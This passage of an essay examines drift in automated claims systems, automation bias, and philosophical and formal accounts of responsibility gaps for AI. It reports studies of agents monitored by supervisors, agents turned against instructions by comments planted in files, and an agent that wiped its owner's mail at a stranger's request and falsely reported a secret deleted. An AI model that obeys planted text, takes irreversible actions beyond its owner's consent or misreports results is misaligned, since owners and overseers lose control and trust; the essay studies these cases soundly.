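Monitoring a whole run is hard because each step can look reasonable. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent that finds the fact it needs in its first search and then searches three more times for the same film. They trained a second agent to supervise the first and intervene when it strayed. The trained supervisor raised the average score across seven sets of questions by 6.66 points, compared with 1.84 points for an untrained one. In a system of five cooperating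 agents, the untrained supervisor made the results worse. These were search tasks with definite answers, so it is less clear how well such a supervisor would do when the purpose is something like treating claimants fairly.

### An alarm that misses the trend

An insurer that keeps good statistics can still overlook drift if it makes the wrong comparison. Suppose its software decides 10,000 claims a month and wrongly refuses 2% of them, and assume, generously, that the insurer eventually learns of every wrongful refusal. If the rate then rises by 0.1 percentage point a month, it reaches 3.2% after a year, and the insurer has wrongly refused 780 more claims than it would have at the original rate.

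The insurer has an alarm that goes off if the rate rises by half a point or more from one month to the next. This is a good way to catch a sudden fault, such as a broken weather feed, but a poor way to catch a trend. Even if the underlying rate stayed at 2%, chance would typically move the monthly figure by

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 point.

A comparison between two months includes the noise from both, about 0.2 point, which is twice the monthly rise. The alarm has about a 63% chance of staying silent for the whole first year. If it does go off, the main reason is usually that chance pushed one month's figure up. The next figure will then probably be lower, and staff will conclude that nothing was wrong.

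A better alarm compares each month with the original 2%. Another option is a cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each month the insurer takes the amount by which the rate exceeds 2%, subtracts a small allowance for noise (here 0.1 point), and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. Suppose both alarms go off at half a point. Without noise, the figures would be:

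| Month | Wrongful refusals | Rise since last month | Rise since the start | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.6% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The cumulative-sum chart raises the alarm in month 4 and the fixed baseline in month 5. Noise can shift these dates, but the fixed baseline has about a 99% chance of catching the trend by month 7. If nothing were wrong, either method would typically run for decades without a false alarm, provided the insurer had measured the original rate accurately.

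The chart has a bigger advantage when the drift is small and then stops. If the rate rose to 2.3% and stayed there, the fixed baseline would have only about a 9% chance of raising an alarm in any one month. The running total would grow by 0.2 points a month and pass the threshold in the third month.

Neither method helps if a manager repeats the shuttle engineers' mistake by explaining away each alarm and raising the baseline, for example to 2.5% after the first alarm and to 3% after the next.

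### Why people miss it too

Insurers rarely learn of every wrongful refusal. They rely on clerks, auditors and appeals to find mistakes, and each can miss a gradual change.

At the original rate, a clerk who reviews 300 files a day would see about six wrongful refusals a day. A month later, she would see one extra every three or four days. Even if she judged every file perfectly, she would be unlikely to notice the increase unless she kept a count, and reviewing files one at a time gives her no reason to keep one.

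Audits do count errors, but often in too few files to detect a change in the error rate. If 2% of decisions are wrongful refusals, an auditor who checks 200 at random should find about four. If the rate rises to 3.2%, the auditor should find six or seven, but has nearly a one in four chance of finding four or fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor would need to check about 1,000 files.

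Appeal numbers can hide a rise in wrongful refusals. If 10% of wrongly refused claimants appeal, a rise from 200 wrongful refusals a month to 320 would produce only 12 more appeals. If claimants also lose confidence in the process and only 6% appeal, the number of appeals falls from 20 to 19, and a manager who watched only appeals would think the system was stable.

Human reviewers are also subject to automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a strict way to measure this bias by counting how often people judge a case correctly and then change their answer after seeing wrong output from a system. This count excludes mistakes they would have made without the system.

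The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when correcting took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. This suggests that a clerk who can approve a refusal with one click, but has to write a justification to overturn it, may let more wrong refusals stand.

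Some people are much less likely than others to follow wrong advice from an AI system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with members of the general public on an identification task with AI advice. When the advice was wrong on easy items, the West Point participants' odds of following it were about 61% lower, after allowing for differences such as age and trust in AI (logit coefficient −0.937, standard error 0.371). If 20% of the public followed it, for instance, about 9% of comparable West Point participants would. The true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

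Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts doing a task that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias in such conditions found much weaker evidence of it. A claims clerk is doing her own job, so she may spot bad recommendations better than these online workers do, although having only a minute and a half per file may make that harder.

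People's reliance on a system can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky first adjusted to the recommendations of a risk tool and then drifted back. So people don't always become more deferential with experience. But if they do, their drift compounds the software's. Suppose the software's error rate rises from 2% to 3.2% over a year, while a clerk who at first caught half of the wrongful refusals comes to catch only a fifth, after seeing thousands of good recommendations. The rate after her review rises from 1% to 2.56%. Customers then face over two and a half times as many wrongful refusals, although the software's own error rate has risen by only 60%.

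### Telling drift from adaptation

Not every departure from the original design is a fault. Staff who follow every rule exactly can bring an office to a standstill, which is why some workers do it as a protest. A claims system that never changed would also fail to serve its purpose, as the example of rising food prices shows.

This objection is hard to ignore because some experiments on AI agents counted behavior as drift that many hospitals and software companies would prefer. In the emergency-room simulation, Menon and colleagues instructed the agents to put insured patients first and then pressured them to treat the sickest first, so an agent that prioritized a critically ill patient without insurance counted as drifting. Saebo and colleagues told some coding agents to write passwords directly into a program, and counted it as a violation when the agents didn't.

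These experiments measure departure from instructions, not from a purpose. If a hospital's purpose is to treat people according to need, an agent that disobeys its instructions by putting the sickest first serves that purpose better than one that obeys. But the agent shouldn't disobey quietly. GPT-5 mini came to favour security because of comments in a file, and Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant similar comments to turn an agent against legitimate instructions. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when it was given comments in favour of more useful data. It would be better for an agent to report the conflict and let someone with the authority to change the instructions decide.

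That person needs to know what the system was for. A useful record would contain:

- the purpose in plain words, including whom the system serves and which harms count against it;
- each number that stands in for the purpose, with any known ways to improve it without serving the purpose;
- the error rates at launch, and a few thousand cases from that time with agreed answers;
- the conditions that the design takes for granted, such as the level of prices;
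- every later change, with its date, the reason for it and the name of the person who approved it.

With this record, the insurer could see that raising its fraud limit from 320 to 384 dollars after prices rose was adaptation, because it returned the share of honest claimants under investigation to 2.3%. Refusing incomplete claims on the first day was drift, because it shortened the closing time but turned away valid claims.

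The old cases help to find the cause of a change. If the system still gives the agreed answers to them but wrongly refuses more new claimants, the world has probably changed. If it gives different answers, the software itself has changed, perhaps because the vendor updated the model. (The old answers need checking from time to time too, since a change in the law or in prices can make them wrong.)

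A record can't determine what the purpose ought to be. An insurer may decide to accept more wrongful refusals to stop more fraud, and the people who run a public benefit programme may want to save money. Those are changes of purpose, so someone entitled to make them should do so openly. The record should compare each change with the original design as well as with the previous version. Otherwise a manager could approve twelve changes that each add 0.1 point to the rate of wrongful refusals, and never have to defend the total increase of 1.2 points.

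## Whether anyone is responsible: many hands and the responsibility gap

Suppose twelve managers at an insurer each approve one change to the claims software, and each change adds 0.1 percentage point to the rate of wrongful refusals. At 10,000 claims a month, each manager causes 10 wrongful refusals a month, and together they cause 120. A claimant who is wrongly refused can't tell which change caused her refusal, and any manager she complains to can truthfully reply that the other managers caused 110 of the 120.

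The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two quick solutions. Blaming the person at the top is unfair if she did not know what was happening and could not have stopped it, and blaming everyone in the organisation equally treats the clerk who objected the same as the manager who overruled him.

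Thompson preferred to ask whether something each official did or failed to do contributed to the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same, since that doesn't change who did it. By this test, all twelve managers bear some responsibility, provided they could have found out what their change would do. The twelfth has the weakest excuse because he could have read about the other eleven. When many people contribute to a result, those responsible can be hard to identify even if there are many of them.

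### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm that involves computers, one of which was many hands. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of them fatal. Programming errors contributed, but so did the manufacturer's decision to leave out mechanical safety devices that earlier models had, its poor testing and its slow response to hospitals' complaints.

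Bugs are another barrier to accountability. Because every large program contains errors, people can easily treat an error as regrettable but unavoidable. Nissenbaum thought this excused too much, since a company can still be at fault for doing too little to find errors or to protect people from them.

People also use the computer as a scapegoat. A clerk who says "the system won't let me" usually ends the conversation, although somebody decided what the system would allow. Software companies often insist on their property rights in a program while using the licence to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

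All four of these barriers can arise without machine learning, even when a benefits office applies a short list of rules. Complexity makes them harder to overcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that the more complex the system, the harder it is to say who was responsible.

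### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines create a worse problem, because there may be no responsible person to find.

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual (which for a candle is just common knowledge) describes what the device will do, and so passes control from the maker to the user. This no longer works for a learning machine, because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift in an office tower learns from the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the delay costs a lot of money. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it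 works, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted this delay because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
3. So nobody is responsible for the harm it does.
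4. Society can't realistically do without such machines, so it has to live with the gap or find a new way to assign responsibility.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the first step. He uses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug and drive on, and the child's parents can demand that he explain what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. When a self-driving lorry kills someone, this could include the engineers, the testers, the compliance officers, the designers of the warning screen and the user. He therefore thinks such cases involve an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias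 describes.

This seems right about the duty to explain, but it doesn't show that anyone is to blame. Kiener accepts that the driver can avoid blame by showing he took due care. Five careful people could each give the victim's family a sincere explanation, and the family might still feel that nobody had taken responsibility for the death.

The second step is less secure than it looks, because there are two things a person might predict. The insurer with ten million claims a year can't say which ones its software will get wrong. But if the errors are independent, it can expect 50,000 of them, give or take about 450. Matthias dismisses such figures in a footnote, on the ground that a statistic about lifts is no guarantee against a lift's errors. That may be fair to the manufacturer in the case of the stranded executive. It's a poor defence for a manager who knows roughly how many people a system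 will harm and can change the number by changing the system. Collective harm therefore leaves less room for a gap than a freak accident does. (There is more room when errors come in bursts, for example because a weather feed fails, since past averages then say little about the next total.)

Someone also chose to deploy the system. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning, but he calls that a different point. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, treat it as the main point. Matthias imagines a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. Rubel and his coauthors ask what would follow if the maker had sold the dog without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. People could demand an explanation for that sale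 even if nobody could have predicted the collision.

The hard case is when the maker tested the dog thoroughly and warned parents, but it still hurt a child in a way nobody had imagined. The maker can give a good account of why it sold the dog. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a reply by Simpson and Müller, who accept that nobody is culpable in such cases and don't find this troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and people tolerate this if the builders kept the risk as low as the technology allowed, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to show. Engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but people still dispute whether such standards can be set in the same way for AI. Until they are set,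 companies can't know how much harm they may excuse as bad luck.

Matthias's fourth step presents too stark a choice. The lift's owner could have kept the learning program and added an ordinary rule that no call may wait longer than five minutes. The lift would have been slightly less efficient, but the executive would have made his meeting. How much control people lose over a learning machine depends partly on how it is designed, and someone can be held responsible for that design too.

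### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In a crash involving a partly automated car, these people might include the driver, the carmaker, the software suppliers and the agency that licensed the driver.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain to each other why something happened. For instance, a doctor may rely on a diagnostic system and be unable to give the patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
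- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Caseworkers used to have discretion over individual cases, but much of it has moved to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private companies whose work the public can't inspect.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or aren't able or motivated to do it. One example is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effect on privacy is someone else's concern.

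The last of these concerns future conduct, like the shared duty Iris Marion Young described, and it often comes before the others. An engineer who assumes someone else is checking for harm may build a system that nobody can explain.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Suppose the claims agent gave a clear reason for every refusal. The householder would know that it had looked up the wrong weather station, but the clerk would still have a minute and a half per file, and the vendor might still think that checking weather stations was the insurer's job. Paying the householder the 250 dollars would make up for her loss without explaining the refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that a technical or legal fix will be enough. They propose instead designing the whole arrangement, including the people and institutions, to respond to the relevant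 human reasons and fit what people can do. They only outline this proposal, and it would be hard to tell when an organisation had achieved it.

They also point out that bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps long before AI. Learning systems add opacity and unpredictability to a problem Thompson had already found among officials.

### Whether it matters if nobody is responsible

John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, gave one reason to worry in a 2016 paper on what he called the retribution gap. People who suffer a serious harm tend to want someone to deserve punishment for it. When a robot causes the harm, the robot isn't a fit target, and its makers may not have done anything bad enough to deserve it. Danaher feared that people who still wanted retribution would find a scapegoat or lose faith in a legal system that punished nobody. This prediction about how people will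 feel may hold for a fatal crash but not for 50,000 mishandled claims, where each victim is annoyed and few know about the others.

According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but thinks people need not consider them a problem. Champagne replies that this makes as little sense as speaking of calamities that don't bother anyone, because people can't be indifferent when something that ought to be there is missing.

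Champagne's reply may be right about the word "gap" but settle little else. Someone who agrees with Königs could drop the word and still say that nobody is responsible for certain harms, and that this is sometimes acceptable. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept itself defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

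It seems more useful to ask what responsibility was supposed to achieve in a particular case. If the victims get compensation and an honest explanation, and the operator fixes the fault, it may not matter much that nobody deserves blame. But the prospect of blame is often what makes an operator do these things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly avoid blame will take less care.

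Danaher himself later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some gaps are welcome. The idea is easiest to see when every option wrongs someone. A doctor who has one ventilator and two patients may be troubled by the choice for the rest of her life, and it might be kinder to let a machine make it. An insurance manager who would rather not refuse claims in person has a similar reason to hand the decision to software, but his relief may not be as innocent as the doctor's, and it does nothing for the claimants.

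In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can include new technological entities. His view has some merit, because people have changed whom they hold responsible before, for example when they began to treat companies as wrongdoers. But such changes may take decades, and the householder needs someone to answer her this month.

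### Whether the system itself can be responsible

If no person is responsible, perhaps the system is. The philosopher Christian List takes this possibility seriously. He compares AI systems with companies and other organised groups, which people already treat as agents.

A group can decide something that none of its members supports, as List and Philip Pettit showed in earlier work. Suppose an insurer's board will launch a claims agent only if it is accurate, lawful and easy for staff to check, and three managers vote on each condition:

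| | Accurate? | Lawful? | Easy to check? | Should it launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the board's rule |

The insurer launches the agent, although all three managers think it shouldn't. If the launch does harm, each of them can point to a vote against one of the conditions. It then seems natural to hold the company responsible. On List's view, an agent is fit for this if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge what is at stake, and has enough control to act on that judgement. A company can meet these conditions through its staff and procedures. List thinks that an AI system could in principle meet them too. (The managers don't get off entirely, since they could have noticed where their voting rule was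 leading.)

Beckers and Teubner (2023) argue in *Human-Algorithm-Hybrids as (Quasi-)Organisations?* that human and algorithmic actions are sometimes so intertwined that models of individual accountability fail. They ask whether the combination could count as a collective actor, which would make it another candidate for responsibility. An example might be a clerk and an AI claims agent that together settle three hundred files a day.

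Unlike software, a company has its own money to lose in a fine, and directors who can apologise and change its rules. The claims agent has no money of its own, and if the insurer switches it off, only the insurer loses anything. Rubel and colleagues add that people can be impressed by an autopilot that saves a ship, but that it would be odd to respect it for this or to resent it for a wreck.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the question of what AI systems really are by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart. A society could then sanction an AI agent without giving it a vote or believing it is conscious. The model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The paper's example is an agent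 that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

For an agent that has no owner, this may be better than nothing. The usual objection is that it would let humans escape responsibility, which is more likely when the thing seized is worth little to its owner. A ship is worth a lot of money, so the threat of losing it brings the owner to court. An agent can be nearly worthless, and its owner can make another copy in minutes. If an agent with 10,000 dollars in its account wrongly refused 50,000 claims worth 250 dollars each, seizing everything it had would pay each claimant 20 cents. Anyone with a risky plan would then have a good reason to put an agent in charge of it. Under Leibo and colleagues' approach, a society could avoid this by giving the agent some duties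 and leaving others with its owner. But where there is an owner, it is hard to see what the agent's personhood adds.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a related doubt about proposals for "electronic personhood". They fear that lawmakers who rely on it may underestimate how much it matters to keep people morally responsible for what AI does.

### Gaps that somebody made

Sometimes nobody seems responsible because an organisation has arranged things that way. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. An organisation launders its agency when it is responsible for some matter, gives another process a part in it, and implies that the process is neutral or reliable. This hides how much of the result is the organisation's own doing, so it fails to account for its actions as it should.

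Their simplest example doesn't involve computers. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing its teachers' anger, so she appoints a committee she knows will abolish it. When the teachers complain, she says it was the committee's decision. If she had appointed the committee because she believed in democratic government, and expected the same result, she would not have laundered anything. She would owe her colleagues an explanation for setting up the committee and could give a true one.

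Houston's school district dismissed teachers partly because of their scores from a program called EVAAS, which it defended as a reliable measure of students' progress. Rubel and colleagues answer that students' progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association had reported in 2014 that most studies found teachers had only a marginal effect on the kind of test scores such programs use. A dismissed teacher couldn't check her own score, because every score depended on the others and recalculating them all would have been very expensive. The district told teachers that they were ineffective, when the real explanation was that it had chosen a poor measure.

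Not every use of software to influence people counts as laundering. Uber's app reminds drivers how close they are to their earnings goal, which keeps some of them driving. Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering, because Uber has openly said why it does it, though the practice may be wrong in other ways. The app also sends drivers predictions of high fares. Each prediction may be fair, but drivers who act on it add to the supply of cars and make high fares less likely. When drivers arrive to find ordinary fares, Uber attributes this to the market. Rubel and colleagues count that as laundering, because Uber designed the pricing system and sent the predictions.

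Rubel and colleagues also use the idea of agency laundering to criticise Matthias. A toy maker who says machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen an injury may be describing a real gap, but may also be using the idea of a gap to avoid questions about testing. One way to tell the difference is to ask who chose the system, what they knew about it at the time and whether they will say so. An agency that adopts a risk tool to replace arbitrary human judgements, and admits the tool's biases, has something to answer for but isn't hiding it. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether an organisation can launder its agency unintentionally. The Houston case suggests it could, since officials might sincerely have believed in the scores.

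Blame can also fall on a person who serves as what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." She took the term from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had little practice at flying by hand at that height. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to treat its data as valid, and it came back when he lowered the nose, so the right response seemed to make things worse. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot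 disconnected. Elish argues that accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' errors, although automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then disconnected when they most needed that skill.

The pilots did make serious mistakes, but Elish's complaint is that they received a disproportionate share of the blame. Ben Wagner, whom Rubel and colleagues cite, lists warning signs that a human's role has become a formality, such as too little time to decide, weariness with the process, and a lack of training or experience. At least one of these applies to the clerk, who has a minute and a half per file. An insurer that told the householder that "a claims professional made the final decision" would be telling the truth, but it would also be using the clerk to hide its own responsibility for the workload it chose.

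### An agent that wiped its own mail

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and wide control of their own virtual computers. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. In one case, someone other than the agent's owner entrusted it with a secret and later asked it to delete the message containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so, with that person's approval, it wiped its whole local mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. But the message was still in the mailbox at the email provider, and the owner had to set up the agent's mail again. Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible when an agent has to choose between its owner and someone else, and say they have no answer.

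Nobody in the laboratory had done much wrong, because the "stranger" was a researcher whose job was to cause trouble. But suppose the same thing happened to a small business, with a real stranger.

The agent fits Matthias's description quite well, because it could rewrite its own instructions and memory and so drift from anything its owner had set up. But his argument doesn't produce a gap here. The stranger knew that the agent was about to wipe its mail and told it to go ahead, so she had knowledge and control. The owner couldn't have predicted this act, but he had given the agent the power to destroy things without asking him, and could have predicted that it might misuse that power. The people who wrote the software around the model could have made it check who was giving the orders, and the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about acts it can't undo. On Kiener's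 account, all of them may have to answer for their part. Responsibility here is diffuse, because each party can point to another who could have prevented the damage.

The agent itself is a poor candidate for responsibility. According to Shapira and colleagues, it didn't realise that wiping the mail would also deprive the owner of it, so it hardly meets List's condition of understanding what is at stake. They place their agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, where an agent can carry out well-defined tasks but can't reliably tell when to hand over to a human. The agent also doesn't need Leibo and colleagues' kind of personhood, since anyone could find its owner. The false report is also a small example of a moral accountability gap, because an owner who relied on it to explain what had happened would have misled everyone he told.

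The case would have to differ in several ways to leave a real culpability gap. If the stranger had only asked the agent to keep a message private, and the agent had wiped the mail unprompted, she would not be to blame. If the owner had also restricted the agent's access and tested the restrictions, the developer and the software's authors had taken every reasonable precaution, and the agent had got round these safeguards in a way no expert had thought of, then perhaps nobody would be culpable. But an owner this careful would probably have kept a backup, so there would be little harm.

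A false gap is much easier to create. If the business told its customers only that "our AI agent deleted your correspondence", without explaining why it had given the agent that much power, it would be laundering its agency. If it blamed the employee who was supposed to be supervising that agent and forty others, it would be using him as a crumple zone.

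## Formal measures of each party's responsibility

The owner, the developer and the stranger could all have stopped the agent from wiping its mail, which suggests that all three are responsible. This doesn't settle how responsible each one is, or what would follow if two of them had needed to act together. Logicians and computer scientists have tried to answer such questions by defining responsibility precisely enough to calculate it.

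### Who could have prevented the harm

Most of these definitions start from the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 in order to criticise it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a strict version, in which a party is counterfactually responsible for a harm if it could have taken an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

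They apply this to two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both factories pollute it:

| | Factory B pollutes | Factory B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Factory A pollutes | Fish die | Fish live |
| Factory A doesn't | Fish live | Fish live |

If both factories pollute, both are responsible, because either one alone could have saved the fish. Jiang and Naumov consider this diffusion of responsibility undesirable because each factory can blame the other, and because people who share a responsibility often leave it to someone else to act.

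Their example of a gap is the decision whether to spare a prisoner on death row. In many American states, the prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both agree:

| | Governor grants clemency | Governor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Board supports clemency | Prisoner lives | Prisoner dies |
| Board doesn't | Prisoner dies | Prisoner dies |

Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have guaranteed his survival, so by this definition nobody is responsible for his death.

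In practice the board decides first. If it supports the petition and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible, because by then he could have saved the prisoner on his own. But if the board refuses, nobody is responsible, even if the governor would certainly have said yes. That conclusion is hard to accept, and *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes another definition that gives a better one. Under it, a party is responsible if it took away the last chance of avoiding the harm, so the board is responsible when it refuses.

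The strict definition can also pick out the wrong party. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit his car, breaking his neck. The lorry driver could no longer have stopped in time, but the uncle could have avoided the crash by driving on. Under this definition, only the uncle is counterfactually responsible. Most people would ask why the lorry was following so closely, but the calculation leaves that out because it starts when the light turns yellow.

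### Changing the order of decisions

Making people decide in turn can sometimes close a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that has to send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each own a red, a white and a blue costume. If they dress without consulting each other and neither man matches Ann, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann dresses first and the men can see her choice, either man could match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann dresses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

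Changing the order of the clemency decision doesn't help, because whoever goes first can doom the prisoner but could not have guaranteed his survival. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, therefore ask who is responsible for the gap itself. If the board had supported clemency, the governor would have been responsible for any execution. By refusing, the board left nobody responsible, so it has "second-order" responsibility for the death. They give the more familiar example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If not, the chair is responsible for leaving nobody responsible for the review.

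If the chair falls ill and nobody replaces her, there is a gap at the second order too, and someone may be responsible for that. Jiang and Naumov proved that this regress ends. When *n* parties each act once, in a fixed order, at least one of them is always responsible at some order up to *n*. The result shows that someone could have kept the lines of responsibility clear, but it doesn't measure how serious it was that they failed to. The dead prisoner's family would probably not accept that the board's main fault was allocating responsibility poorly.

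### When avoiding gaps requires a dictator

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved a more discouraging result in 2018 about groups whose members judge an option on several criteria and use a rule to combine their judgements into a decision. The insurer's three managers decided this way when they voted on whether a claims agent was accurate, lawful and easy to check, and launched it although each of them opposed the launch.

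A single vote rarely guarantees anything in such a group, so Braham and van Hees use a weaker test. A member is responsible if he didn't take the most effective action for preventing the outcome. They also want to avoid what they call fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. In the insurer's case, managers A and B supplied the majority for "accurate", A and C for "lawful", and B and C for "easy to check". It would be natural to hold a different pair responsible for each finding and nobody for the launch as a whole.

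Braham and van Hees proved that, in this setting, any procedure with neither gaps nor fragmentation is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision. To make somebody responsible for every launch as a whole, an insurer would have to let one manager decide and lose the protection the other two provide. Most organisations would reasonably prefer some fragmentation. Each manager can still explain his own votes, and someone can be responsible for choosing the voting rule.

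The result also doesn't cover every decision procedure. Jiang and Naumov point out that many non-trivial ones outside such special settings avoid both gaps and diffusion.

### Degrees of responsibility

The definitions so far classify a party only as responsible or not responsible. Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who vote unanimously to kill a cat. None of them could have saved it alone, so none is counterfactually responsible, although most people would blame all three.

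In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure with degrees. Let *k* be the fewest other changes that would have made a party's own choice decisive. The party's degree of responsibility is then

1/(1 + *k*),

or zero if its choice wasn't a cause of the outcome at all. In the cat's case, one other voter would have had to switch before the remaining votes could go either way, so each voter's degree is 1/2.

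Suppose a board of 11 people votes to launch a harmful product. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six could have stopped the launch by switching, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If it is 8 to 3, two others would have to switch before one member's vote could stop the launch, and each of the eight has a degree of 1/3. If it is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch, and each member has a degree of 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the closest vote and 1.83 in the unanimous one. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, stress that the degrees aren't shares of a total and needn't sum to one.

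Under this measure, a member who votes for a harmful product becomes less responsible when ten colleagues vote with her, which seems odd because she has done the same thing either way. Chockler and Halpern partly answer this objection with a separate measure of blame, which is the person's expected degree of responsibility, given what she believed when she acted. A member who thought that votes of 6 to 5 and 11 to 0 were equally likely would have a degree of blame of (1 + 1/6)/2, or about 0.58, whatever the result. Two gunmen who kill a man with simultaneous shots each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But if each believed he was acting alone, each has a degree of blame of 1, which fits Parfit's view of the case.

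The measure works best when the harm has a threshold. The twelve managers' changes raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 2% to 3.2%. Suppose the harm is a scandal that breaks out once the rate reaches 3%. Without two of the changes, the rate would have been exactly 3%, and any remaining manager could have prevented the scandal by not making his own change. So *k* is 2, and each manager's degree of responsibility is 1/3. But if the harm is the wrongful refusals themselves, there is no threshold, and each manager is responsible for the ten a month that his change caused.

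### The Accountability Horizon

In April 2026 Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, published a theorem that they believe sets a limit on all such allocations. They argue that once AI agents working with people become autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can satisfy four basic conditions, or axioms:

- Attributability: only a party that had a causal effect on an outcome can be responsible for it.
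- Foreseeability: a party's share can't exceed the probability it could assign to the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share has to exceed some minimum.
- Completeness: all the shares for an outcome have to add up to 1.

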